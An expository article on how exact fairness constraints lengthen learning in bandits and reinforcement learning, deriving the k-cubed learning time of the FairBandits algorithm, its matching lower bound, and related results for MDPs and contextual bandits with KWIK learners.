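# How fairness constraints lengthen learning: the time to a near-optimal policy in fair reinforcement learning

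## What is being learned, and what fairness forbids during learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns by trial and error, adjusting its decisions according to the rewards it observes. In hiring, lending or medicine, the decisions it makes while learning affect people, and since 2016 researchers have studied fairness rules that apply during this period. These rules slow learning because an algorithm that may not favour one option over another without good evidence has to spread its choices widely for longer, and it performs worse in the meantime. The delay depends on the rule, how strictly it applies and the kind of problem.

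### A lender choosing among groups

A loan officer has sorted applicants into $k$ groups, and within each group the applicants look the same on paper. In every round, the officer lends to someone from one group and then sees how the loan turned out. Group $i$ has an average payoff $\mu_i$ between 0 and 1, which the officer does not know. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, and the options are called "arms". Lending to one group does not change any group's average payoff, so the officer faces the same choice in every round, but each round gives information about only one group.

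The officer can therefore use a round to lend to the group that looks best so far (exploitation), or to lend to a group with a short record in case it turns out better (exploration). The usual measure of how well a learner balances the two is regret, the expected payoff lost over $T$ rounds compared with always choosing the best arm:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = T\mu_{*} - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{i_t}\Big].$$

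Here $\mu_{*}$ is the highest of the averages and $i_t$ is the arm the learner picks in round $t$. If regret is at most $C\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per round is at most $C/\sqrt{T}$, which falls to a tolerance $\epsilon$ once $T$ reaches $C^2/\epsilon^2$. Good bandit algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$, so they need about $k/\epsilon^2$ rounds, or roughly a thousand with ten groups and a tolerance of 0.1.

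Many of these algorithms rely on optimism. An upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a margin of error to each arm's estimate and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm with few observations has a wide margin, so the rule keeps returning to it until the margin shrinks. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) built such a rule for screening résumés and tested it on the records of a Fortune 500 firm. Between two candidates with the same predicted chance of ending up in the job, their rule picks the one whose prediction is less certain. It would have raised the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among the interviewees from 9.4 to 24.3 percent, whereas a conventional model that picks the highest predictions would have cut it to 4.2 percent. An estimated 27 percent of the UCB rule's picks would have ended up in a job, against 32 percent for the conventional model and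 10 percent for the recruiters. The records hold outcomes only for people the firm interviewed, so these estimates assume that applicants with similar résumés have similar prospects, whether or not they got an interview.

### When decisions change what comes next

A bandit model cannot represent decisions that alter later choices. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) consider a firm that hires repeatedly. Recruiting from the familiar part of the applicant pool may be more productive in the short run, but recruiting more broadly may lead to a stronger pool later.

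A Markov decision process (MDP) models this with $n$ states (here, the make-up of the workforce and of the applicant pool) and $k$ actions (whom to target). Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state, and each state has a reward between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma < 1$ multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead hardly count. A policy assigns a probability to each action given everything that has happened so far, so a learning algorithm is itself a policy.

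The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the expected discounted reward from that state onward under the best policy. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ now and acting optimally afterward. Suppose the firm earns 0.6 in each year it recruits from its familiar pool, but if it switches to a new pool, it earns 0.4 in the first year and 0.8 in every later year. With $\gamma = 0.9$, switching now is worth $0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.8/(1-0.9) = 7.6$. Recruiting once more from the familiar pool and switching next year is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 7.6 = 7.44$. The new pool therefore has the higher $Q^*$, although its immediate reward is lower. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two actions tie at 1.2, and with a smaller $\gamma$ the familiar pool has the higher $Q^*$.

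Jabbari and colleagues call a learner $\epsilon$-optimal after $\mathcal{T}$ steps if, in every MDP and for every $T \ge \mathcal{T}$, it satisfies the following condition with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu^*}\big[V^*(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^*(s_t)\Big] \le \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The distribution $\mu^*$ gives the share of time that the optimal policy spends in each state in the long run, and $s_t$ is the state that the learner reaches at step $t$. The left side is the average value of the states the optimal policy visits minus the average value of the states the learner has visited. No state can be worth more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the permitted gap is $2\epsilon$ times this bound. The condition assumes that every policy settles into a long-run pattern that does not depend on its starting state.

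This standard is demanding. The average runs from the first step, so a learner has to make up for a poor start before it qualifies. If the optimal policy would eventually leave a poor state for better ones, the learner must reach them too, rather than just act well where it is. An older criterion, from Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, let the learner stop in any state from which it could act near-optimally, even if little reward was available from there.

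### Learning time without a fairness rule

Absent any fairness rule, near-optimality takes a number of steps that is polynomial in every parameter of the MDP, including the number of states, the number of actions, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Kearns and Singh's algorithm $E^3$ was the first with such a guarantee. Later work has pinned down the polynomial for episodic MDPs, in which the process starts afresh after a fixed number of steps. The rate is of order

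$$\frac{S A H^3}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in an episode, which plays the part of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The tolerance $\epsilon$ here is a shortfall in the total reward of an episode, which can be as high as $H$.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this many episodes suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and $H$. Their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ after $K$ episodes. Dividing by $K$ and setting the result equal to $\epsilon$ gives the rate above, $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, or $SAH^4/\epsilon^2$ single steps. For 10 states, 5 actions, episodes of 20 steps and a tolerance of 1 (five percent of the highest possible total), the formula gives 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants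 and logarithms. Halving the tolerance quadruples that number, and doubling the number of states doubles it.

In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in the worst case. They obtained a matching lower bound of order $SAH^3\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ by embedding a bandit problem in an MDP. The learner starts in a waiting state and chooses when to leave. It then moves down a tree to one of many end points, picks an action there, and enters a good or a bad state for the rest of the episode. Every combination of departure time, end point and action gives an even chance of the good state, except one, whose chance is higher by a small amount $\epsilon'$. There are about $HSA$ combinations, so the learner faces a bandit with about $HSA$ arms, and finding the best one takes about $HSA/\epsilon'^2$ trials.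 The good state yields a total reward of about $H$, so the best combination's advantage in reward is about $\epsilon = H\epsilon'$, and substituting gives $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$. If the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode, the exponent of $H$ drops from three to two.

A logarithmic gap remained between the learning time that algorithms achieve and the lower bound. Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026) closed it up to a constant in *Closing the Log Gap*, for tolerances below roughly $1/S$ and values of $\delta$ that are not exponentially small.

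These rates are "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner has a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after the stated number of episodes. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) contrasts them with regret, an average measure that suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable. Neither kind of guarantee restricts whom the learner may favour while learning.

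### Exact fairness

Joseph and colleagues devised such a restriction for bandits, and Jabbari and colleagues carried it over to MDPs. Write $p_t(a \mid s)$ for the probability with which the learner picks action $a$ in state $s$ in round $t$, given everything that happened in earlier rounds. The learner is exactly fair if, for every MDP, it obeys the following rule in every round, in every state $s$ and for every pair of actions $a$ and $a'$, except with a probability of at most $\delta$:

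$$\text{if } Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a'), \text{ then } p_t(a \mid s) \ge p_t(a' \mid s).$$

The learner never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one. Actions are compared by their $Q^*$ values, or by their average payoffs $\mu_i$ in the bandit version.

If two actions are equally good, the condition applies in both directions, so the learner must pick them with equal probability. Much of the added learning time comes from this requirement, since the lower bounds of Joseph and colleagues hold even under a weaker rule that only requires equally good actions to be treated equally. Because the condition must hold for every MDP, the learner also cannot act on a guess about which MDP it is in. As long as its data leave a real possibility that two actions tie, or that their true order is the reverse of the apparent one, it must treat them alike.

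The rule is otherwise weak. It allows the learner to favour a better action but does not require it to. A firm could prefer group A whenever A is the better choice, toss a coin whenever B is, and still comply. Jabbari and colleagues concede this and call it a type of "conditional discrimination". The rule's weakness makes their lower bounds more significant, because the bounds also apply to any stronger rule that includes it. It also makes an algorithm that only satisfies this rule less of an achievement. The rule does not require equal outcomes for groups. It also measures merit by the decision-maker's reward, so an action that brings the firm less reward counts as worse, regardless of its effect on the applicant.

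In a bandit problem, actions differ only in their immediate reward. In an MDP, a fairness rule based on immediate reward would forbid the learner to favour an action that gives up present reward for later gains. In the invented example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the firm could not favour the new pool, even though it is the better choice. Ranking actions by $Q^*$ removes this conflict but makes what counts as fair depend on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the same firm would have to recruit from both pools with equal probability. $Q^*$ is also much harder to estimate than immediate reward, because it depends on everything that can follow an action, including rewards in states the learner has never seen.

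The fairness rule applies at every step, including the first ones, when the learner knows nothing. Jabbari and colleagues argue that if the learning period were exempt, the people who happen to come first could be badly mistreated, especially where learning is long or never ends. They also see no obvious way to exempt even a small fraction of decisions, since a learner could use all of its exempt decisions on a correspondingly small group. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, raise a similar worry about clinical trials, where an algorithm can have an excellent long-run average even if it gave a sizeable share of its first patients an expected benefit of zero.

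Fairness during learning mainly rules out the optimistic exploration that ordinary algorithms use under uncertainty. Suppose two groups of borrowers both show an average payoff of 0.5 so far, with a margin of error of 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. A UCB rule lends to the group with the wider margin, because its upper bound of 0.8 exceeds the other's 0.6. But the true averages may be equal, or the other group's may be higher, so the rule has favoured a group without grounds. The conventional hiring model of Li and colleagues is open to the same objection, since it acts on any difference between predictions, however uncertain. Jabbari and colleagues write that fairness generally requires "uniformity in the face of uncertainty". This requirement can conflict with other ideas of fairness, since in hiring the UCB rule brought more Black and Hispanic applicants to interview by giving extra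 weight to uncertainty.

### The optimal policy is already fair

A decision-maker who knew $Q^*$ could satisfy the fairness constraint and still act optimally. In each state, they could choose with equal probability among all the actions with the highest $Q^*$. This policy is optimal, and it is fair because tied actions get equal probabilities and no worse action gets a higher probability than a better one. An optimal policy that always picked the same one of two tied best actions would violate the constraint.

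Always choosing uniformly among all actions is also fair, and it requires no knowledge. A fair learner can therefore start with uniform choice and end with the optimal policy, so fairness slows only the move from one to the other. The learner has to keep choosing uniformly until it has enough evidence to tell the actions apart, which can be a very slow way to gather that evidence. Joseph and colleagues distinguish implementing the optimal policy, which is always consistent with fairness, from learning it. In their bandit problem, fairness raises the time before a learner's average loss begins to shrink from about $k$ rounds to about $k^3$. Jabbari and colleagues showed that learning time in an MDP can become exponential in the number of states.

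### What "stricter" can mean

A fairness rule can be made stricter in several ways, which lengthen learning by different amounts. Reducing $\delta$, the allowed probability that the learner breaks the rule, adds the least learning time. The lower bound of Joseph and colleagues is of order $k^3\ln(1/\delta)$, so cutting $\delta$ from 5 percent to half a percent multiplies it by less than two.

Another way is to shrink a tolerance. Jabbari and colleagues define two relaxed rules with a tolerance $\alpha$. Approximate-choice fairness lets the learner favour a worse action by at most $\alpha$ in probability. Approximate-action fairness lets it favour an action that is worse by at most $\alpha$ in value, and their algorithm for this rule has a guaranteed learning time that grows as $1/\alpha^4$ once $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$.

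Some rules instead guarantee every arm a minimum share of the trials. Russo and Vannella (2024), in *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, show that this multiplies the number of trials needed to identify the best arm by a factor at most on the order of $\min\{1/(1-p_{\text{sum}}),\, 1/(Kp_{\min})\}$, where $K$ is the number of arms, $p_{\text{sum}}$ is the total of the guaranteed shares and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest share above zero. *Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (2026) extends the approach to populations with several subgroups, where the increase again grows with the guaranteed share and stays finite.

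Sarkar and colleagues use a number $q$ to express the strength of aversion to inequality between the people served in different rounds. Their measure of loss after $T$ rounds is of order $\sigma\sqrt{k^{\max(1,q)}/T}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. Reaching a tolerance $\epsilon$ therefore takes about $\sigma^2k^{\max(1,q)}/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to logarithms and factors that depend only on $q$. Raising $q$ up to 1 doesn't change the dependence on $k$, but each further unit multiplies the time by $k$.

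Finally, a constraint can apply to a policy as a whole, as a cap on its total cost does. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study such caps for safety, but a limit on the difference in outcomes between groups can take a similar form. If the returned policy may not exceed the cap at all, learning takes of order $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, where the slack $\zeta$ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the cap. Halving the slack therefore quadruples the time. If the returned policy may exceed the cap by up to $\epsilon$, learning takes of order $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, the same as with no constraint.

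## Choosing among k options: why fair learning takes about k cubed rounds

For the lender's problem, Joseph and colleagues designed an exactly fair algorithm, FairBandits, that begins to perform well after about $k^3$ rounds, compared with about $k$ for ordinary algorithms. They also proved that no exactly fair algorithm can begin to perform well much earlier than FairBandits does.

### The FairBandits algorithm

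FairBandits is a modified UCB rule. It keeps a confidence interval around its estimate of each arm's average payoff, and this interval very probably contains the true average. Like any UCB rule, it finds the arm whose interval reaches highest, but it then chooses with equal probability among that arm and every arm whose interval is linked to its interval by a chain of overlaps.

At the start, every arm is active and has an interval from 0 to 1. Each round then has four steps:

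1. Find the active arm whose interval has the highest upper end.
2. Link any two active arms whose intervals overlap. Two arms are "chained" if a series of links runs from one to the other, even if their own intervals are far apart. Keep the arms that are chained to the arm from step 1, and remove the others permanently.
3. Pick one of the remaining arms, all with equal probability.
4. Observe the payoff and update the estimate and interval of the arm just picked.

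An arm with $n$ observations has an interval that extends on either side of its estimate by

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(\pi^2t^2/3\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $t$ is the round of the latest update. With ten arms and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, 1,000 rounds of uniform choice give each arm about 100 observations and a $B$ of about 0.30, so a typical interval still covers more than half the possible range. The formula keeps the probability of an interval missing the true average in round $t$ below $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$. Over all rounds these probabilities add up to $\delta$, however long the learner runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore, every interval is correct throughout.

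The algorithm is fair whenever the intervals are correct. It chooses all active arms with the same probability, so it favours none of them. It gives a removed arm probability zero, which is fair because that arm is worse than every active arm. The chained intervals cover an unbroken range up to the highest upper end, so an interval that overlaps none of them must lie below them all.

### A chain of four groups

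Suppose that the loan officer has four groups, with these estimates and a margin of 0.10 on either side:

| Group | Estimated payoff | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

Group A is clearly better than group D, since the bottom of A's interval is well above the top of D's, but an exactly fair officer must lend to both with the same probability. A and B could have the same true average, somewhere between 0.70 and 0.75, so the officer must lend to them with equal probability. B and C could also tie, as could C and D, so the officer must lend to each of the four groups with probability one quarter. If the estimates are right, the officer earns 0.575 per loan on average instead of the 0.80 that group A would bring.

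The officer cannot get around this by favouring A slightly over B, B slightly over C and C slightly over D, because each of these small preferences needs evidence that the officer lacks. If A and D have different probabilities, then at least one pair of neighbours must too. Any algorithm that follows the fairness rule must therefore give every option in the chain the same probability.

More data eventually break the chain. If the estimates stay the same, about twice as many loans per group would shrink the margins to 0.07. No two intervals would then overlap, and only group A would remain active. With uneven gaps, the chain breaks at the widest one first. If C's estimate were 0.48, a margin of 0.08 would separate B from C but not A from B or C from D. The officer would then drop C and D together without learning which is better. This is fair because both now have a probability of zero.

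### From interval width to learning time

The regret of FairBandits follows from the width of the intervals and the length of the chain. As long as the intervals are correct, the best arm always remains active, because its interval can never lie entirely below another. Every active arm has had a probability of at least $1/k$ in each round so far, so after $t$ rounds it has roughly $t/k$ observations or more. Putting $n = t/k$ into the formula for $B$ and doubling the result gives the full width of an interval,

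$$\eta(t) \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{k\ln(\pi^2t^2/3\delta)}{2t}}.$$

At most $k$ intervals connect an active arm to the best one, and none of them is wider than $\eta(t)$. The active arm's average is therefore at most $k\,\eta(t)$ below the best. Adding up this loss over $T$ rounds, and leaving out constants, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}k\,\eta(t) \;\approx\; k^{3/2}\sqrt{\ln(T/\delta)}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} \;\approx\; \sqrt{k^3\,T\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

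Two further losses complete the calculation. In the early rounds, an arm may by chance have far fewer than $t/k$ observations, and Joseph and colleagues allow an extra loss of order $k^3\ln(k/\delta)$ for this. With a probability of about $\delta$, moreover, the intervals or the counts fail, and the loss could then be as large as $T$. Assuming that $\delta$ is below $1/\sqrt{T}$ keeps the expected loss from such failures to order $\sqrt{T}$. The final bound is

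$$\text{Regret}(T) = O\!\left(\sqrt{k^3\,T\ln\frac{Tk}{\delta}}\right).$$

Dividing by $T$ and setting the result equal to a tolerance $\epsilon$ gives the learning time:

$$T \approx \frac{k^3}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{Tk}{\delta}.$$

With ten groups and a tolerance of 0.1, $k^3/\epsilon^2$ is 100,000 rounds, compared with 1,000 for a good learner without a fairness rule. With twenty groups, the figures are 800,000 and 2,000. These numbers leave out constants and the logarithm, which is a little over 20 for ten groups. The bound is uninformative before about $k^3$ rounds because it exceeds $T$, the most that any learner could lose.

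The additional factor of $k^2$ comes from the chain, and uniform choice alone would not cause it. A learner could also pick uniformly among its active arms but drop an arm as soon as that arm's interval falls below the leading arm's, regardless of any arms in between. Its active arms would all be within about $2\eta(t)$ of the best, instead of $k\,\eta(t)$, so it would need only about $k/\epsilon^2$ rounds, up to a logarithm. But this learner would be unfair. In the example, it would drop group C while continuing to lend to group B, although the two may be equally good.

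The exponent of $T$ is the same with and without fairness, because even ordinary algorithms cannot avoid regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ unless the best arm is assumed to lead the others by some minimum gap. Such a gap would also help a fair learner. If the best arm leads every other arm by $\Delta$, its interval no longer overlaps the others once $\eta(t)$ is below $\Delta/2$, and FairBandits then removes all the other arms at once. By the formula for $\eta(t)$, this takes on the order of $k\ln(t/\delta)/\Delta^2$ rounds, which is close to linear in $k$ if $\Delta$ is fixed. The time becomes cubic in $k$ when $\Delta$ is about $1/k$, as it is when the arms are spread evenly over a fixed range.

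### Why no exactly fair algorithm can be much faster

To prove their lower bound, Joseph and colleagues used problems in which the averages form a ladder. Every payoff is either 1 or 0, as when a borrower repays or defaults. The rungs of the ladder are $1/(3k)$ apart, and chance places each arm on one of two neighbouring rungs with equal probability:

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{3}+\frac{i}{3k} \quad\text{or}\quad \mu_i = \frac{1}{3}+\frac{i+1}{3k}.$$

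With ten arms, the repayment rate of arm 4 is either 0.467 or 0.5, and that of arm 5 is either 0.5 or 0.533. These two arms tie if both rates are 0.5, and every pair of neighbouring arms has a 1/4 chance of a tie. The last arm earns at least 2/3 per round on average, whereas uniform choice earns at most $1/2 + 1/k$. With ten arms, uniform choice loses about 0.15 per round on average.

The theorem is that, for any $\delta$ below 1/8, every exactly fair algorithm loses at least a constant amount per round on these problems for

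$$T = \Omega\!\left(k^3\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

rounds. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least of this order".

The proof uses the placement of the arms as a starting belief and updates it by Bayes' rule as payoffs arrive. If a learner chooses two neighbours with different probabilities while the updated probability of a tie between them is still above $2\delta$, its chance of being unfair is more than $2\delta$. But a fair learner's overall chance of unfairness is at most $\delta$, so this can happen in at most half of all cases. In the rest, the learner must choose the two neighbours with equal probability until the evidence has nearly ruled out a tie.

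Two neighbouring arms tie only when both are on the rung they share. The evidence about different arms is independent, so the probability of a tie is the product of each arm's probability of being on that rung. The product stays above $2\delta$ as long as both probabilities exceed $\sqrt{2\delta}$. Until the data have largely settled which rung at least one arm is on, the algorithm must therefore choose every pair of neighbours with equal probability, and so all $k$ arms with equal probability.

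It takes about $k^2$ observations to determine which rung an arm is on. After $m$ loans to one group, the expected number of repayments is $m/(3k)$ higher if the group is on its upper rung than if it is on its lower one. Chance shifts the number of repayments by about $\sqrt{m}/2$ in either direction. The expected difference equals this chance variation when $m$ is about $2.25k^2$, or 225 loans to each group when there are ten groups. Reducing the probability of error to the level $\delta$ requires multiplies the number of observations by a factor of order $\ln(1/\delta)$. Uniform choice gives each arm one observation every $k$ rounds on average, so the total number of rounds is of order $k^3\ln(1/\delta)$.

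Knowing in advance the distribution from which the arms' mean rewards are drawn would not help a fair learner. The last arm is always the best or tied for the best, so an unfair learner that knew this could pick it every time and lose nothing. A fair learner cannot do so, because the last arm has a one in four chance of tying with its neighbour. It uses its $k^3$ rounds to gather evidence that the arms differ, even if it already knows which one to choose.

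FairBandits takes considerably longer than $k^3$ rounds on this ladder. With ten arms and a $\delta$ of 5 percent, its interval formula implies about 125,000 rounds of uniform choice before the first pair of neighbours separates, a pair two rungs apart. A lender losing 0.15 repayments per round would lose nearly 19,000 in that time. An unfair learner with the same intervals but no chaining would drop its first arm after about 4,700 rounds. Since $k^3$ is 1,000 here, constants and logarithms account for a factor of about 125. The cubic rate is therefore a better guide to how the delay grows with $k$ than to its length in any one case.

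The theorem concerns the time before the average loss falls below a constant, but the same reasoning covers smaller tolerances. If the ladder spans a range of order $\epsilon$ instead of one third, uniform choice still loses on the order of $\epsilon$ per round. The rungs are about $\epsilon/k$ apart, so each arm needs on the order of $(k/\epsilon)^2\ln(1/\delta)$ observations, and all $k$ arms together need on the order of $k^3\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon^2$. This matches the learning time of FairBandits except for the factors inside the logarithm.

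### Why a smaller delta costs little

A regulator might want $\delta$, the allowed chance of ever being unfair, to be very small. The lower bound grows only with $\ln(1/\delta)$, so it is three times as high for a chance of one in a million as for one in a hundred. The relative increase is smaller for FairBandits, because its logarithm also contains $T$ and $k$. With ten arms and a million rounds, lowering $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises $\ln(Tk/\delta)$ from 23 to 30.

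Reducing $\delta$ takes few extra observations because the probability that an estimate is off by more than a fixed amount falls exponentially with the number of observations. Each tenfold reduction therefore adds about the same number of observations as the last. Adding arms lengthens learning much more, since doubling $k$ multiplies the learning time by eight.

A small $\delta$ also protects the lender. If an interval misses the true average, FairBandits may permanently remove the best arm and lose money for as long as it runs. The regret bound therefore assumes a $\delta$ below $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is one in a thousand over a million rounds. Raising $\delta$ saves little time. The lower bound applies even to a learner with a 12 percent chance of being unfair, and its factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ is then still about 2.

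### How the rate changes under other assumptions

The two bounds match up to logarithmic factors, so later work could not improve on the cubic rate for the same fairness rule and problem. Researchers have instead studied variations of the rule or the problem.

With only two arms there is no chain, and fairness adds at most a constant factor. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds a similar exception for two arms when the learner sees some information, or context, before each choice and payoffs vary smoothly with it. Once the learner has shown that one arm is worse in a given context, it has no third arm to rank, so an existing algorithm designed without a fairness rule satisfies exact fairness with high probability. With three or more arms it may not, because the learner can know that an arm is not the best without knowing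 how it compares with the others.

Zhang and Wang also study a setting in which payoffs are linear in the context and fairness slows learning only slightly for any fixed number of arms. Contexts arrive at random, near ties are rare, and each arm is the best by a clear margin in some share of contexts. Their algorithm chains arms much as FairBandits does, and its regret grows as $\log^2 T$, compared with $\log T$ without fairness. They prove that no fair algorithm can do better. The average loss falls to $\epsilon$ after about $\ln^2(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ rounds, compared with $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ without fairness.

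The extra logarithm comes from setting $\delta$ at about $1/T$. In round $t$, the learner must randomise whenever the estimated payoffs of the leading arms are within about $\sqrt{\ln T/t}$ of each other. The share of contexts where this happens and the loss in each of them are both of that order, so the expected loss in round $t$ is about their product, $\ln T/t$. Over $T$ rounds this adds up to $\ln^2T$. These rates are for a fixed number of arms, so they do not contradict the cubic rate, which describes how learning time grows as arms are added.

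A fair learner can also need fewer rounds if each observation gives information about several arms. In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016) consider applicants whose expected payoffs all follow from one linear formula with $d$ features, so every loan improves the estimates for all applicants. Their chaining algorithm has regret of order $dk\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, which corresponds to about $d^2k^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds. This is less than $k^3/\epsilon^2$ if $d$ is smaller than $\sqrt{k}$. With 100 applicants per round and five features, for example, learning takes a quarter as many rounds.

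Learning is harder when payoffs drift, because a group that the officer dropped years ago may since have become the best, so permanent removal is no longer safe. Shaarad and Dukkipati (2020), in *A Regret bound for Non-stationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, let each average change by up to $T^{-\kappa}$ per round, so a larger $\kappa$ means slower drift. Their algorithm bases its intervals only on recent observations. In each round, it also picks uniformly among all arms, including inactive ones, with probability $T^{-\alpha/2}$. This extra exploration is fair because it gives every arm the same chance.

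The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and must be smaller than about $\kappa/2$. The regret is of order $k^{3/2}T^{1-\alpha/2}$ up to logarithms, so the average loss reaches $\epsilon$ after about

$$\frac{k^{3/\alpha}}{\epsilon^{2/\alpha}}\ \text{rounds}.$$

When payoffs are nearly stable, $\alpha$ can be close to 1 and the time is again about $k^3/\epsilon^2$. At $\alpha = 1/2$ it is $k^6/\epsilon^4$, or ten billion rounds for ten arms and a tolerance of 0.1. This is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might need less time.

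The same cubic factor appears when a regulator or platform must pay others to be fair. In *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents* by Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017), the users of a lending site always choose the borrower with the best average so far, unless the site pays them to choose another. If the site sees the same records as its users, it can get them to follow a fair algorithm over $T$ rounds for a total payment of order $\sqrt{k^3T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average payment per round therefore falls to $\epsilon$ after about $k^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

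If the site sees whom users chose but not how the loans turned out, total payments of order $\sqrt{T}$ are enough to secure fairness in every round with two arms, but with three or more the total must grow in proportion to $T$, so the average payment never becomes small. Permitting about $k^2$ unfair rounds reduces the total to order $\sqrt{k^3T}$.

Under a different definition of fairness, the arms at the two ends of a chain can have very different probabilities. In *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017) require arms with similar payoff distributions to have similar probabilities, with an allowance $\epsilon_2$ in every comparison, so small differences between neighbours can add up along the chain. Their algorithm first chooses arms uniformly until each has a number of observations proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)/\epsilon_2^2$, so this phase lengthens only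 about linearly with $k$. However, they do not bound the payoff lost. Their regret measures how far each arm's probability is from its chance of yielding the highest payoff, and it cannot be converted into a learning time comparable with $k^3$. Another way to relax the constraint is to tolerate small differences in value, so that the learner no longer has to tell close neighbours apart.

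## Choosing between individuals with known features: when fair learning stays feasible and when it does not

So far the loan officer has treated all applicants in a group as interchangeable. A contextual bandit lets the officer use a description of each applicant, such as income and credit history. In each round $t$, one applicant arrives from each of $k$ groups. The applicant from group $j$ has a description, or context, $x_j^t$ and an expected payoff $f_j(x_j^t)$. The officer knows what type of function $f_j$ is, such as linear, but not the function itself. As before, the officer sees the loan's outcome only for the chosen applicant.

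Each group has its own function because the same features can predict different payoffs in different groups. Joseph and colleagues suggest that in college admissions, a test score may predict success less well in a wealthy population that pays for tutors. Exact fairness now requires comparing the individuals present by their expected payoffs $f_j(x_j^t)$. It must hold for every sequence of applicants, including one an adversary arranged to make learning hard.

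Under this rule, learning time is polynomial for linear functions but can be exponential in the number of features for a simple checklist of requirements, which a learner without the rule learns quickly. Linear functions take less time because the learner can tell sooner which of its predictions are reliable.

### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a model of learning, KWIK, that measures this. A KWIK learner receives one description $x$ after another. Each time, it either predicts $f(x)$ or answers "I don't know", and it observes an outcome, which may be noisy, only when it answers "I don't know". With probability at least $1-\delta$, every prediction must be within $w$ of the true value, and the number of "I don't know" answers must not exceed the KWIK bound, $m(w,\delta)$.

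In the simplest noisy case, a learner estimating the unknown bias of a coin needs to admit ignorance at most $\ln(2/\delta)/(2w^2)$ times, which is 185 tosses for $w = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With many possible descriptions, the bound depends on how much one outcome reveals about the rest. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with $n$ regulars, one of whom starts fights while another prevents them. If the owner memorises the outcome for every possible set of guests, he may have to admit ignorance $2^n$ times. If he instead lists the possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, he can cross off at least one pair each time he admits ignorance, so $n(n-1)$ admissions are enough. With ten regulars, memorising could take 1,024 admissions, while the list takes at most 90.

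Linear functions of $d$ features are also easy to learn. Without noise, the learner needs to admit ignorance at most $d$ times, because it can calculate the value of any description that is a weighted sum of earlier ones from their values. With noise, the bound on the number of admissions is of order $d^3/w^4$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Turning a KWIK learner into a fair lender

Joseph and colleagues' algorithm KWIKToFair runs one KWIK learner for each group. In every round it takes these steps:

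1. Ask each learner for the value of its group's applicant.
2. If any learner answers "I don't know", pick one of the $k$ applicants, all with equal probability. If the pick falls on an applicant whose learner did not know, show that learner the outcome.
3. If every learner makes a prediction, put a margin of $w$ on either side of each one, chain the overlapping intervals as FairBandits does, and pick uniformly from the chain that contains the highest prediction.

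A uniform pick favours nobody, and the third step is fair as long as the predictions are accurate. The loss in such a round is at most about $2kw$, since the chain has no more than $k$ intervals of width $2w$. A round with an "I don't know" can lose as much as 1. A learner that does not know gets to see an outcome only about once in $k$ such rounds, so it may force uniform choice for about $k\,m$ rounds, and all $k$ learners together for about $k^2m$. Leaving out constants, the total is

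$$\text{Regret}(T) \approx kwT + k^2\,m(w,\delta') + k^3\ln\frac{k}{\delta},$$

where $\delta'$ is a much smaller failure probability than $\delta$, which allows for every query to every learner. As with FairBandits, the last term allows for unlucky runs of uniform choice.

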